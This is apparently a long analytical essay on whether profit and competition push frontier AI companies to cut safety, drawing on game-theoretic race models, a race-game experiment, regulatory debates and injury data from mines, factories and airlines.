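The mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, and losing them is expensive. But the evidence for it comes from the head of a company it makes look good, and interest in a practice isn't the same as adopting it. Candidates can also tell whether a company publishes reports on the risks of its models, but they will rarely know if it cut a month of testing to meet a launch date. Competition for researchers may therefore do little to encourage safeguards that outsiders can't see.

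Amodei also acknowledges that a company pulls others along more strongly if it leads, but that leading speeds up the whole field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Critics reply that Anthropic gains from the race it warns about. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public. Nobody can observe an AI industry without Anthropic in it, so it's hard to say whether the company has done more to raise standards or to speed up its rivals.

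### When the setting decides

Amodei also argues that setting an example isn't enough. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve AI capabilities, and he proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, as some bank supervisors have. Anthropic committed to this on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which he says requires coordination across the industry and, in some respects, government support. The third step is to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He argues that coordination would give developers time for safety work without losing commercial advantage, which implies that a company slowing down alone would lose some.

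Askell and colleagues had described the same problem in 2019. In a passage quoted by Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, they call the race to the bottom on safety a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better by cooperating but each believes it is in its own interest not to. Axios uses the more familiar name, the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two robot companies sell carts to the same hospitals, and each earns the following annual profit, in millions of dollars, depending on whether it does the extra testing:

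| | The rival tests | The rival skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| **The company tests** | 5 | 1 |
| **The company skips testing** | 7 | 3 |

A company earns $2 million more by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip them and earn $3 million each, although each would earn $5 million if both tested. Suppose a regulator fines any company that skips testing $3 million. Skipping then earns $4 million if the rival tests and nothing if the rival skips, which is $1 million less than testing in either case. Both companies test, and each earns $5 million without paying a fine. The argument for common rules is that they bind all competitors at once and can change what companies do without making them less interested in profit.

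Real competition doesn't always have this structure. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when two profit-maximising firms would slow down without a government making them. Each firm chooses how fast to develop, while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. If the risk of disaster is low, the firms race. If it is high, slowing down is an equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm gains by changing course alone) and racing is not. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

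In that middle range, each firm's choice depends heavily on what it expects the other to do. Lawfare quotes a leading AI company that expects to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably do the same. Verification matters because a firm can secretly move ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that slowing down is harder to sustain the longer a firm's internal progress takes to become visible to its rival. The firms in their model hold back only because a disaster would destroy their own profits, so harm to outsiders that left the firms in business would give them no reason to slow down.

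Competition law can also make cooperation on safety harder. Felstead discusses how an agreement among rivals to pause development could look like an illegal restriction of output, and argues that even the possibility of a lawsuit may deter them. He proposes new legislation and guidance to protect genuine safety cooperation. Thomas reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US competition regulator the Federal Trade Commission, said in September 2026 that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. According to Tom's Hardware, several labs already face an antitrust lawsuit whose plaintiffs call the labs' plans to slow down self-serving.

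A firm's ownership can also change its incentives. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. OpenAI promises in its charter, quoted by Felstead, to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. AGI here means AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. Neither arrangement has kept its company from being among the fastest developers.

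Anthropic later delayed its next model on its own, which is the most obvious exception to the claim that one firm can't slow down alone. A company may be able to withstand a short delay but not a long one, in which case it is useful to ask how long a delay each firm can withstand.

### Who writes the rules

The strongest objection to relying on rules is that the companies with the most money and expertise may write them. Economists call this regulatory capture. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, cited in the New Indian Express column, argued that industries generally acquire regulation and have it designed for their benefit. For example, if every powerful model needed an expensive certificate, the leading firms could pay for it, but their challengers might not be able to. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece, accuses Amodei of seeking rules that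 would entrench Anthropic. According to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026), Huang said in July 2026 that some companies, which he didn't name, hoped for regulations "to their advantage".

One reply is that lawmakers can exempt small firms. A post in defence of Anthropic's policy work, archived by The Code, notes that California's SB 53, an AI safety law that Anthropic supported, doesn't apply to companies below certain thresholds. This helps start-ups but not mid-sized rivals just above them. The New Indian Express column adds that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March 2026, which would be odd if the company had captured the government.

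Companies can also prevent rules that would cost them money. According to the same column, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called President Trump in August 2026 and stopped a proposed self-regulatory body, arguing that it would entrench the three leading labs. Some companies can benefit from rules that favour large firms and others from having no rules, so lobbying alone doesn't show which side is right about safety. The capture objection also depends on its opponents' central claim that rules decide who makes money, because companies would otherwise have no reason to fight over them.

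Karpf shares this worry and agrees that regulation shapes which uses of a technology are profitable, but he questions whether the AI industry should police itself. Outside evaluation raises a similar problem. The New Indian Express column notes that a bank examiner works for the supervisor, whereas the evaluators Amodei describes would enter a lab at the company's invitation and under a contract with it. A government could require labs to admit them and pay their salaries, which would make them much harder for a company to influence.

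### Rival governments and founders' beliefs

Some people think rivalry between states matters more than earnings. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. A government that thinks this way will want speed even from a company with no shareholders. The New Indian Express column describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which two players race for AI. Their choices depend on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and their uncertainty about the prize. Statements like Trump's imply the largest possible advantage for the winner, which leaves the least room for an agreement.

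This would limit what a national law could achieve. A US rule could stop American companies from undercutting one another on safety, but it wouldn't bind Chinese developers. An international agreement would need some way to detect cheating. According to the column, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance, as they could atmospheric tests. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks much the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

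This rivalry is hard to separate from commercial interest, because companies can use fear of China to argue against rules that would cost them money. Huang's case for speed doesn't depend on China, though. When CBS News asked him about a slowdown and competition with China, he said the US should go as fast as it can "irrespective of anybody else", according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*.

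Founders' beliefs may also matter more than profit. Amodei writes that he went into AI because he thought it could speed up medical research, and that he came to believe its risks depend on who builds it and how. He also believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Someone with those beliefs might start a frontier AI company even if it were a poor investment.

But a founder with such beliefs still needs a lot of money to train models, and investors supply it because they expect a return. Investors and customers have therefore selected the founders who are still competing, whatever those founders believe. The clearest evidence of a founder's motives comes from decisions where acting on their stated beliefs would reduce the company's earnings.

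### The questions that divide the three views

The critics, the people who think safety pays, and the people who think rules decide agree on many facts, including that companies want profit and that AI can cause serious harm. They disagree on five questions.

| Question | Profit pushes safety aside | Safety pays | The setting decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does competition lower caution? | Yes, because rivals take the customers of a firm that waits | No, because careless firms lose customers | It depends on who pays for harm and who can see it |
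| Do firms drop safeguards knowingly? | Often, when a safeguard threatens a launch | Rarely, and most failures are mistakes | Yes, if the law makes it cheap and rivals do the same |
| Do they ever accept a real cost? | Seldom, and not for long | Yes, as an investment that pays off later | Yes, if rivals face a similar cost |
| Do unsafe firms pay? | Much less than the harm they do | Enough to make them careful | It varies with courts and regulators |
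| Can the payoffs be changed? | Perhaps, though companies will resist | There is little need beyond existing law | Yes, and this is the main remedy |

A company may delay a product to build its reputation, to avoid a lawsuit, or because its leaders think it right even if it loses money, so the delay alone can be misleading evidence of its motives. Later results help distinguish the first motive from the others, since an investment in reputation should eventually bring in customers. A company that keeps accepting losses it has no prospect of recovering counts against the view that incentives explain everything.

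Comparisons over time are more useful than comparisons between companies, which differ in too many ways. If accidents fall after a country makes firms pay for more of the harm they cause, and the firms keep the same owners and managers, the rule change is the most likely reason. If accidents don't fall, the firms may already have been careful, or the new liability may have been too small or uncertain to affect their managers' decisions.

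## What models and laboratory experiments say about competition and caution

Economists can study whether competition makes firms less cautious without access to companies' internal records. They model what each firm could gain or lose, then work out what a firm interested only in profit would choose. Experimenters can pay people to play the same kind of game. Neither method measures what AI companies do, but both help identify the conditions under which competition makes firms rush.

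### A race with a shared disaster

The prisoner's dilemma between the two robot companies left out accidents. Suppose instead that two firms compete for a prize of 100, and that a disaster caused by either firm would wipe out the prize for both. A hasty firm beats a careful one 80% of the time. If both firms make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. The risk of disaster is 2% if both are careful, 6% if one is hasty and 10% if both are.

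Two careful firms each expect 98% of 50, which is 49. A hasty firm facing a careful one expects 94% of 80, and the careful firm expects 94% of 20. The table shows what a firm can expect in each case:

| | The rival is careful | The rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **The firm is careful** | 49 | 18.8 |
| **The firm is hasty** | 75.2 | 45 |

Haste adds 26.2 to a firm's expected payoff whatever its rival does, so both firms hurry. Each then expects 45, instead of the 49 it would expect if both were careful. They hurry even though a disaster would cost them everything they are competing for, because haste raises a firm's chance of winning by 30 percentage points and the risk of disaster by only 4. A penalty for haste of more than 26.2 would make both firms careful.

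Suppose a disaster also costs outsiders 1,000. Their expected loss is 20 when both firms are careful and 100 when both are hasty. Haste by both firms therefore costs outsiders an extra 80 but costs the two firms only 8 in total, so the firms would spend at most 8 to set up and police a binding agreement to be careful.

Making the firms pay for harm to outsiders deters haste only if each firm's payment depends on who was hasty. One firm's haste adds 40 to the outsiders' expected loss but earns the firm only 26.2, so a firm that had to pay the full 40 would be careful. If the firms split the cost of any disaster equally, haste would cost a firm only 20 and would still be profitable.

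### Skill, hostility and information

The advantage of haste matters as much as the danger. If a hasty firm beat a careful one only 52% of the time, it could expect 48.9, slightly less than the 49 it would get by being careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in AI & Society in 2016) explores this point with an early formal model of an AI race. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. It succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between teams.

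If n teams compete and none of them knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of s = µ/(e × n), capped at 1, which is complete safety. Here µ is how much skill counts relative to cutting corners, and e is the hostility between teams. When µ and e both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and accept a 50% chance of disaster, while five teams choose 0.2 and accept an 80% chance. If hostility falls by half, two teams choose complete safety. A higher µ also makes teams safer.

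Information about capabilities can also make the race more dangerous. With two teams and the same values of µ and e, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, and stays at 67% if each also learns its rival's. Teams that know they are weak take more risks to catch up, and leaders that see a rival close behind take more risks to stay ahead. Adding teams can sometimes lower the risk of disaster if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take more risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

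Armstrong and colleagues assume that each increase in safety slows a team by the same amount. Their model therefore can't be used to test whether safety slows developers down, and it would exaggerate the problem wherever careful engineering also improves the product.

### Racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Dziuda as explaining that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was still in the market, so the firm may as well take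 part and hope to win.

The two-firm game can produce the same result. Suppose a disaster would cost each firm 500 on top of the lost prize. Each firm still does better by hurrying, but when both hurry, each expects to lose 5 (45 from the prize minus 50 from the risk of disaster). If one firm dropped out and its rival's haste alone still created a 6% risk, the firm that left would do worse, with an expected loss of 30.

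This gives firms a reason to want common rules even if they are not altruistic and do not wish to shut out competitors. A company can join a race it dislikes and lobby for a limit that binds everyone, both for its own profit.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can slow its rivals by convincingly committing to move more carefully. The usual proposal to restrict computing power can backfire because, when the market is below the critical size, firms with more resources spend enough of them on safety to lower the risk, although they also reach AGI sooner.

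### How much of the haste comes from the prize

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to quantify the race between AI labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The paper models three labs during a "takeoff period", which runs from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research and the rest to serving customers. A catastrophe at one lab destroys the stakes of all three. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so labs that take longer know more about safety when they reach the most dangerous stage.

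In the model, labs that race each spend 50% of their computing power on capability research. The takeoff period lasts 18 months and has a 75% probability of ending in catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff, the research share falls to 0.06%, the period lengthens to 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 6%. Progress continues at that share because the model assumes that computing power doubles every six months. The rule counts only the labs' payoffs, so it leaves out harm to the public and benefits to customers.

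In Gan's model, labs race for two reasons. The contest for commercial leadership rewards whoever arrives first, and each lab counts only its own third of the danger that its research creates. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay cuts the cumulative hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the effect of a month's head start on a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. Three labs deciding together would accept the delay for only 0.25%.

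The share of the extra risk that the contest explains depends on the order in which Gan removes the two causes:

| What Gan removes first | Probability of catastrophe after that step | Share of the gap due to the contest |
|---|---|---|
| The contest | 12% | 91% |
| The shared hazard | 33% | 39% |

The contest's share averages 65% across the two orders. The order matters because the causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives every advantage of speed three times as much weight. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44%, and the shared hazard becomes the larger cause.

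The 18 months is an input to the model that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, along with the 75% probability and the number of companies. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose to spend 50% of their computing power on research. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for labs to race this fast in such dangerous conditions, but not that they do. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, the other forces push labs beyond the 50% share even without the contest.

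In Gan's model, a single lab can partly slow a race. If one lab cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule achieves. Rivals could speed up instead if the prize were smaller relative to the rest of the labs' value. Requiring every lab to give 25% of its computing power to safety lowers the probability only to 54%, because the labs respond by raising their research share to 75%. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for audits but sets no speed limit, to leave the race as fast as before.

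Gan also finds that labs would slow to the jointly best pace if each published its capability findings immediately, because none could then get ahead. Real companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they release.

### When a profit-seeking firm would slow down

Gan's labs choose a speed and keep to it, but real companies can watch one another and react. In the two-firm game, the ability to react matters most when haste is very dangerous. If one hasty firm creates a 40% risk of disaster and two create a 60% risk, a firm facing a careful rival expects 49 from care and 48 from haste, so it stays careful. Against a hasty rival, it expects 12 from care and 20 from haste, so it hurries. If two hasty firms instead created an 80% risk, a firm facing a hasty rival would expect only 10 from haste, less than the 12 from care, so both firms would be careful.

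Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* finds the same three ranges in a race that unfolds over time and shows where the boundaries lie. Suppose a firm's profit grows by 20% a year when it develops at full speed and shrinks by 10% a year when its rival does, while safety knowledge advances at half of full speed. If both firms slow to the pace of safety, each firm's net profit growth falls from 10% a year to 5%. They prefer this to racing if the risk of disaster from outrunning safety is above 5% a year. A firm that slows down while its rival races loses 10 percentage points of growth, so it does this only if the risk is above 10%. Between 5% and 10%, either racing or restraint can last.

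Firms give up less by holding back when safety knowledge advances faster. If it advanced at 80% of full speed, the boundaries would fall to 2% and 4%. These results hold for firms that start level and haven't already got ahead of safety knowledge. If safety is far enough behind, the firms race on because they would lose too much by waiting for it to catch up.

Companies also need to know whether a rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that cannot resume development once they stop. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a predictable point. If they find out slowly enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, because a firm that stops may wait too long for its rival to follow. Racing until disaster is also an equilibrium if each firm thinks its rival may be unwilling to stop under any circumstances. When trust is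 low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

Better monitoring can make firms less willing to stop. At middling levels of trust, somewhat faster detection encourages each firm to let the other stop first, since it will soon find out and can then stop safely itself. Only much faster detection makes stopping attractive again. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams became more reckless when they learned how capable everyone was. The two findings are compatible because knowing that a rival is close can tempt a firm to hurry, whereas monitoring lets a firm slow down once it knows the rival has stopped.

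### When competition makes firms more careful

Tsoy studies ordinary accidents rather than catastrophes and finds that competition can raise safety spending. The firm that sells the final product pays for its failures, while the company that supplies the language model does not. In Tsoy's example, travel agencies use chatbots that might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Each failure damages the agency's reputation or brings a fine, so an agency that prevents failures lowers its costs and can take business from its rivals.

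This gives each agency more reason to spend on safety than the agencies have as a group. Under Tsoy's formulas, if four firms sell products that are about halfway between unrelated and identical, a safety improvement that adds $1 to the industry's combined profit adds $2 to the profit of the firm that makes it and subtracts $1 from its rivals' combined profit.

Even this extra spending may be too little. The industry's profit doesn't include the harm that accidents do to consumers, and Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. Competition can also reduce total safety spending, because each firm sells less and so saves less when it prevents accidents. The supplier in the model has a weaker incentive to invest in safety, because its work helps every agency but it recovers only part of the benefit in the fees it negotiates. Frontier AI companies are in the supplier's position when they sell access to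 their models to other businesses.

The disagreement with the racing models comes mainly from who bears the harm. A travel agency that causes an accident bears the loss, while its rivals don't. In a race where one reckless firm can cause a disaster for all of them, each firm ignores the part of the danger that falls on its rivals.

It also matters whether buyers can tell that a firm cut corners and care that it did. Suppose they can and do in the original two-firm game, so a hasty firm wins only 40% of the time against a careful one. Against a careful rival, a hasty firm then earns 37.6 and a careful firm earns 49, so both firms are careful, even though the technology and the risk of disaster are the same as before.

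The risk also depends on how much labs gain by being first. When Gan makes the contest half as decisive, the racing labs cut their research share from 50% to 8%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. People who accept the same model but disagree about whether an early lead in AI lasts will therefore disagree about how much competition lowers caution.

### An experiment with a race for money

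All these models assume that firms calculate their best move. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, instead observed what people do. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Each participant played a company racing against another participant.

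In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. A safe move advanced a player by one step and an unsafe move by one and a half. An unsafe move also earned more points immediately. It earned 2.4 points against a safe move and 2 against an unsafe one, while a safe move earned 1 point against a safe move and 0.6 against an unsafe one. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth on. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

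The winner, or each tied player, faced a possible setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. Its probability was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The next table compares how often people played unsafe, from the second round on, with what two players could each expect from an average game of nine rounds:

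| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 points | 61.2 points | 64% |
| 60% | 59 points | 27.2 points | 56% |
| 90% | 59 points | 6.8 points | 56% |

When the maximum risk was 90%, more than half of all choices were unsafe, even though two players who always chose unsafe could expect almost nine-tenths less than two who always chose safe. One reason is that a few unsafe moves can greatly raise a player's expected score. In a nine-round game against a rival who always played safe, a player who made one unsafe move would win with only a 10% risk of a setback, and could expect about 99 points instead of 59.

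Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance. They expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later, after participants hadn't behaved as their first model predicted. That group played unsafe significantly more often than the others in direct comparisons, but the difference wasn't significant in the main regressions.

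The result most relevant to racing came from an unplanned analysis. Among players who had just played safe and whose position in the race was about average, an unsafe move by the rival was associated with about 1.8 times the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round (coefficient 0.607). If such a player had a 50% chance of choosing unsafe after a safe move by the rival, the chance after an unsafe move would be about 65%.

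The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players chose safe in a round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it wasn't significant when the researchers left out the player's first-round choice. After choosing unsafe themselves, players who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to do so again. In the type of regression the researchers registered in advance, the links between unsafe choices and both the rival's move and race position fell just short of significance.

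The researchers then built a model with four simple strategies, two of which copy the rival's last move, and it reproduced the broad differences between the groups. But they chose the strategies after seeing how people played, so the fit isn't independent evidence that people copy their rivals. The lagged results are also only associations, because a player's move and the rival's previous move both depend on everything that happened earlier in the game.

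Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game. The models differed widely in how they responded to risk, to rivals and to their position in the race, and some changed their choices when the researchers described the same rules differently. In races with three to five players, unsafe play didn't rise steadily with the number of competitors. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the game, so their choices are poor evidence of how people or companies would behave.

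The experiment with people has a more basic limit as a test of whether competition lowers caution. Every participant had a rival, and the rules of the race were the same in every group, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful on their own. The stakes were a few pounds, and the players weren't managers answering to investors. Unsafe moves also risked only the player's own earnings, whereas the main worry about companies is that they risk other people's safety. Injury records from mines and factories come closer to that situation, because the managers who set the pace there are rarely the ones who get hurt.

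## Profit pressure and accidents in older industries

Mines, factories and airlines have decades of injury and accident records, which AI companies lack. Since 1983, every US mine has had to report its injuries, workforce and working hours to a federal regulator each quarter, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics collects injury logs from hundreds of thousands of workplaces a year. Economists can match these records to company accounts and market prices to check whether more people get hurt when a company is short of money, unusually busy or under pressure from investors. Employers must log injuries whether or not the press reports them, so the records avoid much of the bias in a list of scandals.

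The comparison with AI has limits. Most of the injured people in these records are employees, who can demand more pay for dangerous work, join a union or claim compensation. Their employers therefore pay for more of the harm than an AI company does when its product misleads voters. Factory managers also usually know which guard or inspection would have prevented an accident, whereas AI developers often have to identify the hazard first.

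### When money is short

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, linked the injury logs of 25,380 US workplaces from 2002 to 2009 to the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, and compared each workplace with itself over time. When a parent company's debt rose by one standard deviation, or about 22 cents for every dollar of assets, the injury rate the next year was higher by 5.6% of the average. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5%. Injuries did not predict later debt, so the cost of accidents probably wasn't driving companies into debt.

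Indebted companies may still differ from others in ways their accounts don't show. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore studied three events that changed how much cash some companies had for reasons unrelated to safety. For each, they compared the change in injuries at affected workplaces with the change at similar unaffected ones.

| Event | Affected workplaces | Injuries, per standard deviation of cash flow |
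|---|---|---|
| 2004 tax holiday, which let companies bring foreign profits home at a 5.25% tax rate instead of 35% | Those whose owners had foreign profits | 8.7% fewer with more cash |
| Credit crisis of 2007–08 | Those whose owners had a lot of debt falling due | 11.9% more with less cash |
| Swings in the oil price, 2002–09 | Non-oil workplaces whose owners also produced oil | 8.4% fewer with more cash |

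Each experiment has a weakness. Injuries in the two groups were already moving differently before the credit crisis. The oil comparison covers only 150 workplaces at 19 companies. When Cohn and Wardlaw matched workplaces only within the same industry, the tax holiday's effect was no longer statistically significant in their standard regression, though it was significant in a model designed for count data. But the three events affected largely different companies, so the results are unlikely to all be biased in the same direction.

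Injuries also seem to cost shareholders money. A one-standard-deviation rise in a company's injury rate was associated with a 6.1% fall in its market value the following year, which Cohn and Wardlaw convert into roughly $99,000 per injury. They advise treating that figure with caution, and badly run companies may have both more injuries and lower values. If the estimate is roughly right, though, companies short of cash are cutting safety spending that would have paid for itself. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. The US Chemical Safety Board blamed it partly on a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

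The robot company could likewise put off a $50,000 fix to its hospital carts because it couldn't pay next month's wages, even though the fix would save it money.

Airlines, where customers are also at risk, show a similar pattern. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 US airlines between 1957 and 1986. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the following year, or about 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate was imprecise, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average. This makes it less likely that the link exists only because well-managed airlines are both more profitable and safer. The link was strongest at small airlines, while the largest showed no clear effect. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the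 US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may hold them more tightly to its standards.

Losing money may affect safety more than gaining it. *Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* (2018) covers 33 changes in US states' corporate tax rates between 2002 and 2011. In the year after a tax rise, injury rates rose 6% relative to workplaces in states without a change, and 9.4% relative to workplaces in counties just across the state border. Injury rates did not fall after tax cuts. They did fall after the 2004 tax holiday, although the holiday was a far larger windfall for the companies that used it.

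Filer and Golbe, however, found in 2003 that firms with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the sample was small, and that a company can cut safety in ways that hurt workers without breaking a rule. They also cite a working paper by Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, which found that companies with more debt are more likely to recall their products. This finding is closer to the case of AI and robotics, where the main worry is the safety of a company's products rather than its factories.

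The finding applies best to small robot makers, which have to pay for parts, factories and testing long before they have much revenue. A start-up that needs another round of investment to survive resembles Rose's small airlines, but without FAA oversight. The largest AI companies can raise billions of dollars, so a lack of cash is a less convincing explanation when they cut a test short.

### When demand is booming

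If poverty were the whole problem, companies would be safest in good times. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, tested this on US metal mines. A mine in their model chooses its output q and its safety equipment E to maximise

p × q − κ × A − R × E

where p is the price of the metal, A is the number of accidents, κ is what each accident costs the mine, and R is what it pays to rent or finance equipment. Accidents rise with output and fall with equipment and training T, but training takes workers away from production. A higher price therefore changes accidents in three ways:

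dA/dp = A_q × dq/dp + A_T × dT/dq × dq/dp + A_E × dE/dp

Here A_q, A_T and A_E are the effects on accidents of slightly more output, training and equipment. The first term is positive because the mine produces more and moves into riskier ground. The second is also positive because the mine trains people less when their time is worth more. The third is negative because a mine with better finances can borrow more cheaply to buy safer equipment. Theory alone can't determine whether the first two terms outweigh the third.

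Charles and colleagues combined the world prices of 16 metals from 1983 to 2015 with each mine's quarterly reports. American mines produce too little to move world prices, so a jump in the price of gold is outside a gold mine's control. After a 1% price rise, mines increased working hours by 0.33% in the next quarter, and injuries per full-time worker rose by 0.15%. Inspectors on routine visits found 0.13% more violations of safety rules. If the relationship held for large changes, a mine whose metal doubled in price would have about 11% more injuries per full-time worker.

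Other explanations account for little of this. Severe injuries, which are hard to hide, also rose, so the increase isn't just workers reporting more injuries when they feel secure in their jobs. Injuries rose most among new recruits, who get hurt more often, but they also rose among people with more than three years in the industry. Future prices had no effect on current injuries, as we would expect if the price was the cause.

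Charles and colleagues separated the effect of cash from the effect of demand by looking at companies that own mines producing different metals. When the price of silver rises, a gold mine under the same owner may receive some of the extra cash, but the gold it gives up during an hour of training is worth no more than before. A 1% rise in the prices of the metals produced by the owner's other mines reduced a mine's injuries by 0.021%. The price of a randomly chosen metal that the company didn't mine had no effect.

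A shortage of money and a boom in demand both make work more dangerous. A company short of money can't afford safeguards, while a company with plenty of orders can afford them but loses more sales for each hour it spends on them. In the mines, the effect of high demand was stronger. It was also about twice as large at mines in bigger groups as at stand-alone mines. Mines in a group can draw on their sister mines for cash, so money had not been the obstacle to safety and the extra revenue did less to improve it.

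This result is probably the most useful one for thinking about frontier AI companies, which have money and face booming demand. Their scarce resources are computing power and experienced researchers' time, and using either for safety testing delays new products. In one respect, mines probably understate the pressure on these companies. A mine that slows down loses some output, but it doesn't lose the market to a rival, because it can sell whatever it produces at the world price. Safety in mines fell without a race, and a race would add to the pressure not to wait. On the other hand, much of the extra danger in a mine comes from tired people working faster near heavy machinery, and nobody knows how strongly the same pressure affects software testing.

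### Forecasts and owners

Analysts publish forecasts of a company's quarterly profit, and missing one even slightly can sharply lower the share price. eBay's share price fell 22% after its results for the last quarter of 2004 came in one cent per share below expectations. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, studied firms that met the forecast exactly or beat it by no more than two cents, which are the most likely to have cut costs or pushed staff harder to reach it. They report in their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), that the injury rate at these firms was about 12% higher than at others.

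According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, which covers data on 868 firms from 2002 to 2011, about 1 worker in 24 was injured at firms that just met their earnings forecast, compared with 1 in 27 at other firms. Among firms that just met the forecast, injuries were more common where they had cut discretionary spending and where output per worker had risen. The link between just meeting the forecast and injuries was weaker in unionised industries, in states where injuries raise insurance costs more, and at firms that depend on government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk.

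Caskey and Ozel can't observe pressure directly, so they infer it from a company's results, and a company that cut corners and still missed its forecast falls into the comparison group. But a study of 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007 is consistent with their findings. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* reports that Peter Madsen found airlines safest when their profits were far above or far below target. Each 10% of distance from the target was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. This complicates Rose's finding that poorer airlines have more accidents, because an airline with no hope of hitting its target may stop cutting costs to reach it.

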